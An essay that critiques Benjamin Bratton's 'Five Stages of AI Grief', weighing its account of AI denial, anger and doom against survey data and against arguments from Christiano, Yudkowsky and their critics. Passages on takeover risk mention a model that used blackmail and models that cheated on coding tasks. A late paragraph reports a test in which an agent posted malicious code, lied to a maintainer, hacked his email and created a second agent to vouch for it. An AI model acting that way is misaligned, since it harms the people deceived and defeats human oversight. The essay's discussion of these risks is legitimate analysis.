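# Benjamin Bratton's "The Five Stages of AI Grief" and its critique of AI doomers

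## What is the essay, and how does it sort reactions to AI?

Benjamin Bratton's *The Five Stages of AI Grief* is an essay about how people in the West have reacted to artificial intelligence. The magazine Noema published it on 20 June 2024. Bratton, born in 1968, is an American philosopher of technology and a professor at the University of California, San Diego. His best-known book, *The Stack*, is about how worldwide computing changes political sovereignty. He also directs Antikythera, a research program on the philosophy of computation. The Berggruen Institute incubated Antikythera and publishes Noema, and Bratton mentions both connections in the essay.

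Bratton argues that much of the Western debate about AI is a kind of mourning. In his view, people are losing the belief that intelligence belongs to humans, and they express that loss in their opinions about AI. He takes five labels from the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross (denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance) and uses them to sort critics, regulators, safety researchers and enthusiasts.

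### The argument

Bratton starts from Sigmund Freud's claim that science had repeatedly hurt human self-regard. Copernicus moved the Earth from the center of the universe, Darwin put humans among the animals, and psychoanalysis, Freud argued, showed that the conscious mind is not in charge of itself. Bratton uses "Copernican trauma" to mean the distress that follows when a discovery removes humans from a privileged place. He adds neuroscience to Freud's list because it has left less and less room for a mind separate from the brain, and biotechnology because it turns artificial material into life. He considers AI another such trauma "in the making". If people can build intelligence out of other materials, it is not unique to humans, and it may not be what it feels like from the inside.

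Bratton says that trauma brings grief, and that losing a belief can hurt the way losing a person does. So he turns to the five stages in Kübler-Ross's *On Death and Dying* (1969).

People in denial hold that AI is not real, not intelligent, or just hype. People in the anger stage see AI as a threat they must resist, sometimes violently. Bratton describes bargaining as the hope that legislation, ethics and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits people intend) will bring the technology under control. Depression is the expectation of catastrophe, and he places the "doomers" here, people who think advanced AI may well cause human extinction or something comparable. People who have reached acceptance see machine intelligence as the product of an evolutionary process that nobody steers, and they take comfort in its inevitability. Bratton counts even acceptance as grief.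 He ends with his own position, "non-grief", which is outside the five stages.

Bratton gives too little support for the step from trauma to grief, which requires a loss. Kübler-Ross worked with terminally ill patients, and when one refused to believe the diagnosis, "denial" was a fair word because the diagnosis was right. But Bratton's deniers dispute whether machines have taken away the uniqueness of human intelligence. Calling them deniers assumes they are wrong, which he has to show separately in each case.

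### Typology or diagnosis?

Bratton limits the scheme to Western responses, which he considers less universal than Westerners imagine. The stages come in no particular order, and real people do not stay in just one. He calls the scheme "mere typology" and says it is not a psychological diagnosis. He thinks every stage holds some truth and that AI carries real risks that people should identify and reduce.

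Bratton does not keep to the limit on diagnosis, though. He grants each stage a kernel of truth, but in the same sentence he also finds "neurosis and self-deception" in it. He opens each stage with a list of "symptomatic statements". He suggests that people may hold these positions because they feel right, serve a political purpose, fit earlier commitments or flatter the people who hold them. He leaves out the possibility that someone holds a position because the evidence seems to favor it. He closes by saying that he does not feel grief himself. One could keep the five categories without the clinical vocabulary, but they would then need names like "AI is overrated" and "AI does harm", and a reader would naturally ask whether each is true.

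Some people do grieve over AI. In *Grief in the AI Age*, Brad Frost applies the same five stages to a shock he says he has felt himself. His testimony is good evidence that he is grieving, but much weaker evidence that a linguist who says she is worried about the training data is grieving too.

The five stages have a poor reputation among bereavement researchers. Kübler-Ross drew them from interviews with the dying, and people later applied them to the bereaved. A 2007 study of 233 bereaved people by Paul Maciejewski and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA, found that acceptance was the most common response from the beginning, and that yearning, which is not among the five, outweighed both anger and depression. On average, the responses did peak in roughly the expected order, but a decade later Margaret Stroebe, Henk Schut and Kathrin Boerner reviewed the evidence and urged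 clinicians to stop guiding mourners by stages. This does little to weaken Bratton's essay, since he claims no order. But he has no scientific support for treating these five reactions as one family, a grouping he takes from Kübler-Ross's book.

### Denial

Bratton sees some value in denial. He writes that doubt is the right first response to anything that looks unprecedented, and he credits relentless criticism of the older rule-based programs with helping to move the field to deep learning, in which a network learns from data. He objects to people who cherry-pick AI's failures and change the standard once AI meets it. He sorts them into three kinds: phenomenological, political and procedural.

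Phenomenological denial starts from the body, as in the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that intelligence makes sense only through embodied experience. Bratton hears a popular version of this argument when people say that AI is not intelligent because it cannot write a great opera. He replies that the speaker usually cannot write one either. This answers the opera argument but not Dreyfus, whose point concerned the everyday skill of a body finding its way around the world, which does not depend on being able to compose.

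Bratton does better against the slogan that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". He doesn't name its source, but Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* attributes it to the scholar Kate Crawford. He answers that something people make from minerals is artificial in the ordinary sense, and that prediction in the service of goals is a large part of what most theorists have meant by intelligence.

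Bratton next criticizes Bender, Gebru and colleagues' *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the source of a well-known insult for language models. He reduces the paper to the complaint that AI does stochastic reasoning and no real thinking. The paper does make a similar claim, that language models, which learn to predict strings of text, manipulate linguistic form without understanding language. But the question in its subtitle is whether such models can be too big, and much of the answer concerns problems that could exist even if the models understood language. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They also argue that text from the internet overrepresents dominant viewpoints, that developers gather more of it than they can document, and that the communities least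 likely to benefit from the models are the most likely to suffer the environmental damage.

Political denial, the second kind, means claiming that AI is unreal in order to oppose the companies that make it. Bratton thinks these critics switch between "it is not real" and "it is real but dangerous" and don't mind the contradiction because they care only about the politics. He calls the worst cases "AI Lysenkoism", after the Soviet agronomist whose rejection of genetics became state doctrine. Some critics may well argue this way, but the two claims are often compatible. For example, an honest person can lose a job because people believe in a polygraph that cannot detect lies.

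Bratton never explains what he means by procedural denial, but he seems to have in mind the experts who bet against deep learning. His example is "the Marcus Loop", named for the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The phrase comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. Bratton has co-written with him and is a visiting researcher in his research group. In the loop, a critic never admits a mistake. He declares something impossible, and when it happens, he says it doesn't really count. He then predicts that it will soon fail, and when millions of people adopt it instead, he says it is bad for society.

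In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus answered a similar portrait by the technology journalist Casey Newton, and much of his reply also applies to Bratton's essay. Marcus says that of course AI is real, and that he uses speech recognition and GPS navigation almost every day. He expects human-level AI to come, though not soon and not from large language models alone. He considers those models both overrated and already dangerous, and sees no tension between the two, since a system that is blind to facts is well suited to propaganda. He adds that newer models may correctly answer the particular questions he once published and still fail on the general class of problem.

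The distinction is sound, but a critic can use it to dismiss any evidence. The blogger Scott Alexander pressed this point in an exchange with Marcus on Astral Codex Ten, before the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Alexander observed that most of the flaws on Marcus's earlier lists had disappeared in later models, and that Marcus could not name a kind of reasoning problem that such models would never solve. Alexander put the same questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child lacked a model of the world too. He was close to undecided about whether scale would be enough, but he objected to Marcus's confidence that it would not.

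### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

Since then AI models have taken on harder problems than the deniers' trick questions. According to Fortune (2026), they solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede list the results that followed in 2026: in May, the refutation of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős; in September, a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids; and in October, hundreds of further results. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude.

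The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a simple estimate. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code within a day, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) titled his post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and later added a note for readers who missed the irony.

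This rules out some forms of denial. Emily Bender, the first author of the parrots paper, once told TIME that expecting a machine-learning system to learn things outside its training data is expecting magic, and WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* reports her view that these systems neither reason nor create. But no training set contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If Claude only recombined familiar steps, it found a combination that mathematicians had missed for 167 years, and most people would call that reasoning. Claude also has no body, so the proof counts against the popular version of Dreyfus's argument. A correct proof does not settle whether there is any understanding or experience behind the output. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that the parrot critique is refuted on some readings and still valid on others, and that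 people keep confusing these readings because nobody defined the phrase clearly.

Marcus's response is a fair test of the loop. Two days after the announcement, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued against extrapolating from it. He noted that a brilliant mathematician had guided the work for months, and that it relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formalized mathematics that has no equivalent in medicine or business. This fits the "it happened, but" part of Bratton's loop. The loop's opening move is harder to find. In the reply to Newton, Marcus had listed mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses that nobody had robustly solved, but he was judging the models of the day and did not claim that solving it was impossible. That judgment is now out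 of date for mathematics. He also gives Lean too much of the credit, since Lean checks an argument that a person or a model still has to find. But events could disprove his claim that progress will be slower where no machine can check the answers. If they do, the test of the loop will be whether he admits it.

He compared the proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which he thought led to little else. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, discussing the fluid equations in Scientific American, had already used the same match to mark a turning point.

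De Toffoli and Duede object for a different reason. They want to reserve the word "proof" for something that gives people insight, which 17 million lines of code do not. Aaronson agrees that mathematicians will want to rebuild the ideas for themselves, and expects this to take years. Bratton's category does not fit this dispute well, because the dispute is about what mathematics is for. Someone can share De Toffoli and Duede's view and still accept that the hypothesis is true and that AI helped establish it.

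Both camps can best avoid moving the goalposts by naming the test beforehand. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent doomer, as saying that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Yudkowsky conceded that before the proof, one could reasonably ask whether AI was just solving the famous problems that happened to suit it.

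None of this affects objections about harm and power. A theorem about prime numbers has no bearing on how much electricity a data center uses, who owns the models, or whether an insurer uses one to deny claims. If anything, the objection to concentrated power becomes stronger as a few companies' systems become more capable.

### Anger

Those objections belong to Bratton's second stage, anger, which he writes may be "focused less on what AI does than on what AI means". His examples include a Berlin campaign against Google and the crowd in San Francisco that set fire to a driverless car on Lunar New Year. He thinks the attackers in such fights need the enemy for their self-image: "David attacks Goliath so that he may be David." He finds the same pattern across politics, where reactionaries defend the soul and human dignity, the left defends its own version of a vital spark, and the center defends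 history as it understands it. All of them assume that humans are exceptional.

A rough test of the distinction is whether an objection would remain if someone repaired the harm. No repair would satisfy a person who thinks that a thinking machine insults the image of God, so Bratton's reading fits that person. It doesn't fit many of the critics he has in view. When the research institute DAIR looked back on the parrots paper in *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), one harm it cited was the exploitation of workers who filter hateful content. Better pay and conditions would largely meet that complaint. A critic on the podcast Voices of VR in 2026 listed the limits of language models, the concentration of wealth and power in the largest computing companies, and surveillance by governments that are becoming less democratic. These are claims about what AI does, and each can be checked against evidence.

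Sometimes one person raises both kinds of objection. Bender's slides for *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026) discuss both "ghost work", the hidden human labor behind AI products, and the "computational metaphor", the practice of describing minds as computers. The first objection is about conduct and the second is about meaning. Bratton disagrees with her on the second, since he thinks computation has taught us something true about minds.

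Bratton grants that there are "plenty of reasons to be wary" of AI as companies now build and deploy it, but he examines none of them when he discusses anger. In *Is the Media Studies Cabal in the Room With Us Right Now?* (Cybernetic Forests), a reply to a later Bratton article, Eryk Salvaggio sees this weakness in any philosophy of technology cut off from material effects. Because Bratton doesn't examine those reasons, a reader can't tell how much of the anger is about meaning. His examples show that some of it may be, but the burned car is about the easiest one he could have picked, since it came with no argument to assess.

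## Is fear of AI catastrophe a form of grief, as Bratton says?

The doomers whom Bratton places in the depression stage have published many arguments, often with probabilities, unlike the crowd that burned the car. Readers can therefore check his description of them against the doomers' own writing.

Bratton makes several claims about doomers, and each needs its own evidence. He writes that they take "a certain satisfaction" in competing to describe the worst outcome, and that they think hope is for dupes. He also thinks their story flatters people in the AI industry, because if AI may end humanity, whoever runs it must be very important.

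Bratton begins his history of the doomers with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied low-probability catastrophes and closed in 2024. Later doomers, he says, dropped the "low probability" part and came to believe that a runaway superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, was inevitable. He partly blames the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had promised for years that accelerating technology would let people transcend their biology. He adds that the same people, on the same blogs, swing between ecstasy over salvation and despair over apocalypse, which he compares to manic depression.

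Bratton puts a second group under depression too: academics, lawyers, journalists and policy analysts, from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to the think tank RAND. He thinks they see AI as a threat to their duty to "supervise and narrate society" and imagine themselves as underdogs without asking whether they are the establishment. That is a fair question. But critics of this kind often reject the fear of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, from early 2024, reports their complaint that this fear distracts from discrimination, privacy and labor rights. It is odd to give the same diagnosis to people who fear extinction and people who consider that fear a distraction.

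In his 2023 lecture *After Alignment*, which Antikythera published a year before the essay, Bratton called the view that AI poses an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) "possibly very sensible". He said that public debate had not always represented this view as well as it should. He reserved his mockery for the public panic of that spring, which he called a "piety game" in which intellectuals competed to say that we are "more fucked". In the essay he is still mocking, but he acknowledges only in general terms that AI carries real risks.

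### Inevitable, or likely unless someone stops it?

Much of Bratton's case depends on the word "inevitable". He writes that depression is a rational response to a predetermined reality, even if it isn't rational to think that reality is predetermined. So if doomers think catastrophe is avoidable, his diagnosis doesn't apply to them by his own standard.

Bratton's history starts in the wrong place, because Bostrom did not treat existential catastrophe as a remote possibility. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, three years before he founded the institute, he wrote that it would be misguided to put the total probability, from all causes including nuclear war and engineered disease, below 25%. Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The respondents expected superintelligence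 within 30 years of human-level machine intelligence, and put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. Both estimates of the risk are open to dispute.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closer to Bratton's description. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional. According to Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), the book's thesis is that AIs trained with anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours and, once they are more powerful than humans, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's probability of doom as above 95%, between Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% and Yann LeCun's under 0.01%, though it warns that people mean different things by "doom".

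Someone can be nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built, and still hope that it won't be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that anyone builds it, and that everyone dies in 95% of the cases where someone does. The total risk is then 47.5%. A treaty that cut the chance of anyone building it to 10% would cut the total risk to 9.5%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a treaty, and it would make little sense to draft one against something inevitable. Bratton's word is about right for Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99.9%.

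Paul Christiano gives lower numbers and says more about what they mean. He pioneered training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, led alignment work at OpenAI, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), in Forbes Australia, reports that he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

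Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's definition of an AI takeover. AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance of takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real figure is lower because governments will step in to slow development.

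A week later, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down.

These numbers are frightening, but Christiano has not always expected the worst. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In a 2023 interview that Fortune (2023) covered, he put the chance of a takeover in which many or most humans die at 10 to 20%, and the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at up to 50-50. Since then, he has mainly changed his timeline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*,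 remarks that apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, one reason his view changed was that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

### The pause button

People who think a catastrophe is avoidable tend to ask someone to prevent it, and Bratton's 2023 lecture is harshest on these appeals. In March of that year, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked AI labs in an open letter to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bratton doesn't name the letter, but he mocks a call to push "the imaginary Red Pause Button". He says the call's backers knew that no such button exists and that bad actors would not comply, and he hints that they might benefit later from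 having signaled their concern. In his view there is no "Them" to petition. He concedes that "very good and smart people" signed the letters of that spring, and that "who is in charge" is the right question.

Bratton was right that there is no pause button for AI. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies agree that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

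Bratton's claim that there is nobody to petition is less convincing. Christiano thinks that if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a pause, it would be reasonably likely to happen, though he admits his view is not widely held. He also sees the problem of bad actors as a reason to pause now. According to Constantin, Christiano thinks the companies' security is too weak to stop theft, so if they slowed down later for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and get ahead. He therefore wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he expects to take at least months and possibly a year.

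### What AI researchers expect

Christiano could be an outlier. In the best-known survey of the wider field, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers with publications in top AI venues. The 1,321 who were asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and answered, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

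The survey's organizers tried to allow for the effect of wording on answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes of this kind, drawn from four variants. The median answer was 5% for three variants and 10% for the other.

A team at University College London let researchers describe their concerns in their own words. Very few mentioned the end of the world, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still mention misinformation first.

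The choice of sample matters even more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience of a talk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the same question, and their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. People who attend an event on AI risk are not a random sample, and judging the field by them would make Bratton's portrait seem more convincing than it is.

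The researchers' probabilities date from 2023, before the results that alarmed Christiano. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could favor that policy whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives extinction at least a 10% chance and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer for whom the Toronto lectures are named, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Both men describe extinction as possible rather than inevitable, and they think a one-in-ten chance of it is far too high.

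Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable system with almost any goal will also seek self-preservation and resources, because both help it reach the goal. The least worried experts knew the least about such concepts. This makes it harder to dismiss the fear as ignorance, but it doesn't establish that the fear is right, because people can know more about an idea than skeptics do simply because they believe in it, as with astrology.

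The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more demanding test, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some skeptical, and asked them to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved much. The participants expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. But when they considered the next thousand years and a broader set of severe harms, the worried group said 40% and the skeptics 30%, which means much of their disagreement was about when such harm would come.

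Bratton could fairly cite the stubbornness on both sides as a sign that temperament influences their estimates, but that would apply to the skeptics' 0.12% as well.

### Rivalry, flattery and salvation

Nobody seems to have measured whether doomers enjoy trying to outdo one another's bleak forecasts. Gallows humor is common on some online forums, and Bratton may have spent time on them. But bleak forecasts often come with a search for a way out. In the comments on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a LessWrong post, one reader doubts that even 100 years of work would solve the technical problems of alignment. Instead of giving up, he concludes that it has become much more important to make humans more intelligent.

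The flattery claim is more plausible, since it is surely exciting to think that one's job will decide the fate of the species. But it explains only the fear of insiders. In September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Most of them have no part in building AI, so the thought doesn't make them feel important. Some insiders also give up the work that would make them important. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* mentions that a colleague of the researcher had resigned over similar concerns.

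Of Bratton's claims, the one about salvation and apocalypse has the best evidence. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay that sorts the ways AI could turn out badly, remarks in passing that LessWrong, where much of the doomers' theory developed, is driven by "the age-old quest to defeat death". Yudkowsky set out in 2000 to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, and later became its most famous opponent. But he changed his mind once, over several years, and gave reasons, which is different from flipping back and forth.

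Other apparent mood swings are disagreements between people. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* recounts how the writer Vernor Vinge warned that runaway machine intelligence might bring the "physical extinction of the human race", while Kurzweil was confident that humans would stay in control.

A person may also feel both hope and fear simply because the outcome is uncertain. In the journal version of their survey, Grace and colleagues report that 48% of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. A patient facing risky heart surgery might likewise have both hope and fear about the operation without being manic.

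### Does it matter why people believe it?

Even if Bratton were right about all the doomers' motives, they could still be right about AI, just as a hypochondriac can have cancer. Judging a belief true or false by where it came from, rather than by the reasons for it, is the genetic fallacy.

A psychological explanation weakens the case for a belief when it shows that people would hold the belief whether or not it was true. Someone who learns that a clock showing three has stopped loses a reason to think it is three o'clock, but hasn't learned that it is some other time.

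The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a listener puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and then hears a warning from an insider. If the insider loves to feel important, he might give that warning 80% of the time whether or not the danger is real. The probability of a real danger and a warning is then 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, and the probability of no danger and a warning is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. Given the warning, the chance of danger is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.72) = 10%, so the warning gives the listener no reason to change his estimate.

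Now suppose a more honest insider would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real but only 40% of the time if it were not. The same calculation gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.36), or about 18%. A critic who exposes the insider's vanity can bring the listener's estimate back down to 10%. Lowering it further requires evidence that AI is safe, which the insider's vanity does not provide.

Bratton's case is stronger if the listener took his original 10% from the same insiders, because the listener then has to give that up too and go back to whatever he would have thought without them. This is a real worry about a small community whose members read and quote one another. But it applies only as far as the belief rests on testimony, because an argument's merits don't depend on who wrote it.

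Bratton also doesn't show that doomers would say the same thing regardless of the facts. Christiano brought his dates forward after particular results. Hinton, as Field reports, spent his career assuming it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people, and now says nobody knows how to control them. Either man may have misread the evidence, but both seem to be responding to it. Motives are just as easy to find on the other side. Many people who call AI safe own shares in AI companies, and Bratton takes comfort in his own theory of AI, which a doomer could call denial.

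### Critics who go after the evidence

Web searches turned up no direct reply to Bratton's essay on LessWrong or from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The only direct comment they found was from Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology. In July 2024 he said he completely agreed with Bratton about AI and human uniqueness, but would call the change a revolution, not a trauma. Doomers have, however, answered other people who compare their views to religion. Of these comparisons, the best-argued recent one is the essay by Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, a company trying to automate work with AI. They therefore have a financial stake in the answer, but by the reasoning above, that doesn't refute their argument.

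Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's method closer to theology than to science. Bratton could have said the same, but they base their judgment on the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. By their count, its main chapter on why AIs would go wrong contains a fictional dialogue of roughly 800 words, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, and almost no research on real models. The online appendix lists real incidents, such as a model that used blackmail and models that cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are recognizably human vices, so they count against the theory that AIs have alien drives.

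They also reject the book's comparison with evolution. Natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection directly, so the result should be easier to predict. They also deny that people will get only one try. They see a long period between a harmless AI and one that could take over the world, when AI would be like Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't conquer anyone. Developers can use that period to find and fix problems.

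Several people defended the doomers in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader had reposted the essay. One argued that demanding empirical evidence misses the point, because the dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable, and when researchers produce it earlier, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. This reply is reasonable, but if neither good behavior now nor bad behavior in the laboratory can settle anything, outsiders have little to go on except the argument itself. Another commenter called alien preferences a red herring, since a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, even with ordinary selfish wishes.

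An incident that Christiano described in Toronto supports that second reply. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, an agent running on Claude posted malicious code on the software platform GitHub to complete its task. When a human maintainer stood in the way, it lied to him, hacked his email, and set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. People use the same trick on each other, so there is nothing alien about this, but it was still harmful.

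The incident also fits what Barnett and colleagues say about the middle stretch, because people caught the agent and could still respond. Barnett and colleagues expect fixes from this period to carry over to stronger systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think a fix that works on an AI too weak to resist may fail on one that can resist, and that nobody will get to try again.

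## What does it mean to call AI a planetary technology?

When Bratton calls AI planetary, he means that the Earth produced it, through humans, by the same long process that produced cells and brains. His account begins with the formation of the Earth, whereas doomers such as Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the few years around the first superintelligence. He had worked out much of this view before he wrote "The Five Stages of AI Grief," and it explains why he doesn't grieve over AI.

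### Computation as something a planet does

In *The Stack*, Bratton argued that smart grids, cloud computing, phone software and the systems that give every device an address look unrelated but form one structure. He called it "an accidental megastructure", according to his European Graduate School profile. It is accidental because nobody designed the whole. In his review, *Architectures of Managerial Triumphalism*, R. Joshua Scannell called the book "often brilliant and regularly exasperating".

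In *Planetary Sapience* (2021), Bratton traces this structure from mines in central Africa, through data centers and undersea cables, up to the screen of a phone. He also asks readers to imagine a sped-up film of the Earth's 4.5 billion years. Continents break apart, oceans form and life spreads. In the last moments, satellites and cables suddenly wrap the planet. He calls them a "smart exoskeleton" that lets the Earth work out its age and whether it is getting warmer.

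Bratton's main example is climate science, which he discussed in *A Philosophy of Planetary Computation* (Bratton, 2025), a January 2025 talk at the Long Now Foundation. In his account, supercomputers use measurements from satellites, ocean sensors and ice cores to simulate the past, present and future climate. People learn from these simulations that they have been changing the planet, and only then can they think of themselves as responsible for it. He borrows a distinction from the novelist Stanisław Lem between instrumental technologies, which do a job, as a bulldozer does, and existential ones, which change how people understand the universe, as the telescope did. Bratton thinks computation is both, and he expects AI to teach people what thinking is.

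Bratton exaggerates a little when he credits planetary computation with our knowledge of climate change. The chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand in 1896 that extra carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. But nobody could have tested and refined that prediction in such detail without computers, so it is still a good example.

What Bratton gains by treating the Earth as the knower is less clear. Noema's *Planetary Computation And The Pattern That Connects* (2022) quotes him describing climate models as a "self-disclosure" of the Earth's intelligence. That is true in the sense that climate scientists are part of the Earth. But the models have shown warming for decades, and people still argue about whether to pay to stop it, so the Earth's knowledge of itself doesn't automatically lead to action. Bratton made much the same point in 2021, when he wrote that the direction had to come from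 "the purposes to which we put it". He wanted people to use computation to reshape the Earth deliberately, after centuries of doing so by accident.

### Walker, Lovelock and language

In "The Five Stages of AI Grief", Bratton connects this picture to evolution by drawing on Sara Walker, an astrobiologist and theoretical physicist who works with Antikythera. Walker thinks of life as lineages that run for billions of years and include technology. In her view, selection produced both the robot and the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins.

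In the Long Now talk, Bratton sketched how species reshaping their surroundings might eventually lead to AI. Species that do this capture more energy and grow in number. Reshaping their surroundings well takes intelligence, which works better when individuals can share abstract ideas, so language becomes useful. AI then develops from language and speeds up the reshaping. He told the audience to treat this as a napkin sketch, which is a fair description because he offered no way to test it.

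He also argues that intelligence exists less in single brains than in the structures that connect them, above all language. This is the most useful part of the theory because it suggests why AI developers got so far by training on text. If people have stored their intelligence in language for thousands of years, a model of language should pick up much of it. He pointed out that the AI company DeepMind had bet heavily on games, but language turned out to be "the trick".

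Bratton ends the essay with James Lovelock, who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things and their surroundings regulate the Earth together. Lovelock published his last book, *Novacene*, in 2019, the year he turned 100. As Bratton tells it, Lovelock calmly reported that complex intelligence might be passing from biological to electronic life, and was happy to die knowing it. Bratton shares his calm and calls it "the happiest news possible" that the evolution of intelligence does not peak with humans.

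### How non-grief differs from acceptance

People at the acceptance stage also see AI as the product of a long evolution. Bratton takes their questions seriously but says acceptance is "in a rush to abdicate". If the world could not have been any other way, nobody is guilty or has reason to be disappointed, and he suspects this relief is much of the attraction.

Bratton names no one as an example of this stage, but the founders of Mechanize, whose criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares came up earlier, would fit. In their essay *The future of AI is already written*, quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), they say that the "only real choice" is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it.

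Non-grief keeps the evolutionary story without the claim that things had to turn out this way. Bratton writes that today's AI was not inevitable and is certainly not the AI to come, so nobody should treat it as final. He is surely right, but doomers agree, since they mostly fear systems that nobody has built yet. They disagree with him about what those systems will do, and non-grief as he defines it leaves that question open.

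### Clock hands

Acceptance combines two claims that need separating: that some kind of machine intelligence was bound to appear eventually, and that people have no choice about its form, timing or safety.

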